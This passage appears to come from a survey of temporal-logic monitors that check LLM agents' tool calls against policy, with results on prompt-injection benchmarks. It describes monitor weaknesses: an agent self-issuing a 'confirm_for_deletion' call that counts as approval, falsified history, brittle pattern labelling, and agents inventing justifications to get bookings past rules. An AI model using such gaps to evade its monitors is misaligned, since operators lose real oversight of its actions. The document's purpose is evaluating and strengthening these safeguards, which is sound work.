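G ∀r (cancel(r) → Y O confirmed_unflown(r))

The verifier rejects the plan because one path reaches the cancellation without this check. A monitor that checks only the trace would detect the omission when the agent tries to cancel. Other rules in Soteria track data between calls. For example, a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation.

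The verifier evaluates the rules at every possible end of the plan, so it can also confirm that the plan always includes a required later action, which makes the method well suited to Rule B. But the agent may depart from its plan, and Soteria sometimes has to proceed with a plan it could only partly verify. A second component therefore checks each call during the run and blocks violations. This component can't make the agent send a receipt, so later actions are assured only while the agent follows a fully verified plan.

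Soteria reached 100% conformance on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models, while no alternative exceeded 93%. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative for each model and benchmark, and 1.7 times as high on average. These gains support the idea that an agent needs to know how to continue after an action is blocked.

### Who decides that an event happened

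A formula uses propositions such as "approve", but a log contains tool calls and sentences, so each step must first be labelled with the propositions that are true at it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model for this labelling and a program, TRAC, to check the order. TRAC rewrites the formula after each step, as ContrAgent does.

TRAC detected violations better than language models that read the log and judged compliance directly. Even with small labelling models, it matched or beat frontier models used as judges. In controlled experiments, the judges became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the numbers of rules and propositions grew. Distance doesn't affect the rewriting step, because F receipt stays in the formula until the agent sends the receipt, whether that takes two steps or two thousand.

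TRAC can also predict violations and intervene by changing what the agent reads or replacing what it produces. Alamdari and colleagues report that this significantly reduced violations while largely preserving task performance.

However, they define their formulas on infinite traces. One of their example rules, that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, has the same form as rule B. A log that ends with an unpaid invoice therefore leaves the rule undecided.

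ContrAgent labels events without a language model. Its propositions are fixed tests, such as whether a tool's name, an argument or a message matches a pattern, or whether a counter is below a limit. The same contract can block a call during a session and score the finished log. Xiao and colleagues describe ContrAgent as competitive with language-model judges, trained classifiers and other guards on four benchmarks. Its clearer advantages are that it always gives the same verdict on the same trace and takes orders of magnitude less time per call.

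A fixed test can make the same mistake every time. For example, a pattern that searches a manager's message for "approved" also matches "not approved". A language model would probably understand the difference, but it may label the same message differently on another day. MENTOR uses a language model for this labelling. In its travel example, business class requires an urgent reason, and unguarded agents often invented one. If the labeller accepts the invented reason, the formula permits the booking.

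### Past rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested past rules on logs that other researchers had published, without running any agents themselves. They converted each recorded run into a list of events, evaluated the rules with MonPoly and compared the results with the benchmark's labels. Anyone can therefore repeat the test on the same behaviour, but it can't show how an agent would react to being blocked.

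They wrote five general rules of the form

G ∀x (risky(x) → O approved(x))

where "risky" stands for one of five types of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. The main test used AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o without defences.

| Runs | Number | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
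| Harmless runs | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%, because there were only 123 harmless runs. Across 22 models without defences, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

On these logs, the rules don't examine history, although they appear to. AgentDojo records no approvals, so O approved(x) is false at every step. The implication risky(x) → O approved(x) is then equivalent to ¬risky(x), so each rule bans a type of action. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts.

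This explains why detections and false alarms rise together. In the banking runs, where harmless tasks also involve payments, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel runs, where few tasks move money or send data, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. These percentages reflect how common risky actions are in each kind of work more than how well the rules recognize an attack.

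The logs have no timestamps, so they can't be used to test rules with time windows either. The published results therefore depend as much on what the logs record as on temporal logic. On a log with real approvals, the same formulas would allow an approved refund and flag an unapproved one.

At this rate, a shop would get more false alarms than it could handle. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack and the measured rates still held, only about one alarm in 420 would be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

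An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, the agent broke a rule before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call, so a monitor could have stopped it by checking the call before it ran. In the remaining 29.9%, the agent broke no rule.

A second collection, STAC, contains 483 attacks made up of calls that look harmless individually. The rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of them, or 71.8%. MonPoly and two other monitors, DejaVu and VeriMon, flagged the same 347. This agreement is good evidence that the monitors evaluated the formulas correctly, but any mistake in the labels would affect all three.

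One attack the rules missed involves such a weakness. The agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deleted the entry. The labelling program counted the third call as an approval, so the rule was satisfied. But the agent made that call itself, and nothing in it showed that a person had agreed. The shop should record an approval only when it comes from someone with the authority to give it.

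Kekatos and colleagues also found two mistakes in their own labelling. A short search pattern for approvals matched the names of unrelated tools, and some read-only calls were counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. Under rule A, a call wrongly labelled as an approval can hide every later violation, because O approve stays true for the rest of the trace.

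More specific rules did better when the logs did contain relevant history, as the rule about known payees showed. But recorded history can be falsified, and a rule that relies on it then gives the wrong result. In the tests, better records of where each piece of information came from (its provenance) restored detection without adding false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues propose a twelve-field log format that would make rules about history enforceable. For the shop's rules, the log needs at least a time, a session, a customer and an amount for each refund, and an approval record that the agent can't write.

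### The systems compared

| System | Rules | When it checks | End of the session | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | order of calls, with conditions on data | while the model writes a call | no separate verdict | 100% conformance, utility up 3 to 5 points | no place for open obligations |
| AgentLTL | finite-trace operators, order and counts | before each call and after the run | scores "eventually" rules | warnings helped five of seven models | artificial tasks, and repeated calls get through |
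| ContrAgent | finite-trace contracts | before each call or on a finished log | open obligations fail | competitive on four benchmarks | literal pattern tests |
| MENTOR | W, G and F, with argument constraints | before or while the model writes a call | blocks "done" while an obligation is open | small guarded models beat unguarded proprietary ones | language models translate and label |
| Soteria | earlier calls and data flow | the whole plan, then each call | checks every end of the plan | 100% conformance, 1.7 times the task success | later actions depend on following the plan |
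| TRAC | LTL on infinite traces | during a run or on a log | open obligations stay undecided | small labellers match frontier judges | labelling errors |
| MonPoly study | past operators with data and time | recorded runs only | irrelevant to past rules | flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, 29.3% of harmless runs | logs without approvals or times |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks, rules and measures differ. Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for nine main claims in this field and gave seven of them the lowest rating, mostly because each depends on one or two studies in narrow domains.

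### What perfect conformance covers

Agent-C and Soteria both report 100% conformance to their written rules. Each system blocks any call that would break those rules, so if the program works and the test uses the same rules, the result must be 100%. The figures for unguarded agents and for task success are more informative. The former show how often the guard was needed, and the latter show how much it hindered the agents' tasks.

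Even a reasonable formula can be narrower than the policy sentence it formalizes. One τ-bench policy tells the agent to identify a customer "by email or name+zip" before doing anything else. The corresponding rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts only the email lookup, so it would block an agent that had correctly identified the customer by name and zip code. Their full set of rules may cover this case.

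A second printed rule is too broad, though Kamath and colleagues call its formula a faithful translation. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula checks that the payment method is the original one or that its identifier contains "gift_card", but it doesn't check whose card it is. Unless the refund tool or another rule does, a refund to a stranger's gift card would break the policy and still count as conformant.

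Small error rates add up over a whole manual. If each of 20 rules independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is only 36%. Labelling errors add up over a session in the same way. With 99% accuracy per step, a 50-step session has a 61% chance of having no labelling errors. Many such errors are harmless, but a false approval before a refund is enough to defeat rule A.

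Checks are also limited by what they cover. A rule about tool calls doesn't cover what the agent tells a customer, so an agent can promise a refund that it isn't allowed to issue. Soteria's clause-by-clause check focuses on calls that change data. A monitor that starts each session with an empty history can report that every session conforms while the deployment as a whole breaks rule C.

The shop can estimate the remaining error by having people compare a random sample of sessions with the manual, without looking at the formulas. If they find no violations in 300 sessions, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, assuming the reviewers miss nothing. For a 1% yearly risk, the shop would need a rate of one violation in 36 million sessions, and confirming that would take a sample of about 108 million sessions with no violations.
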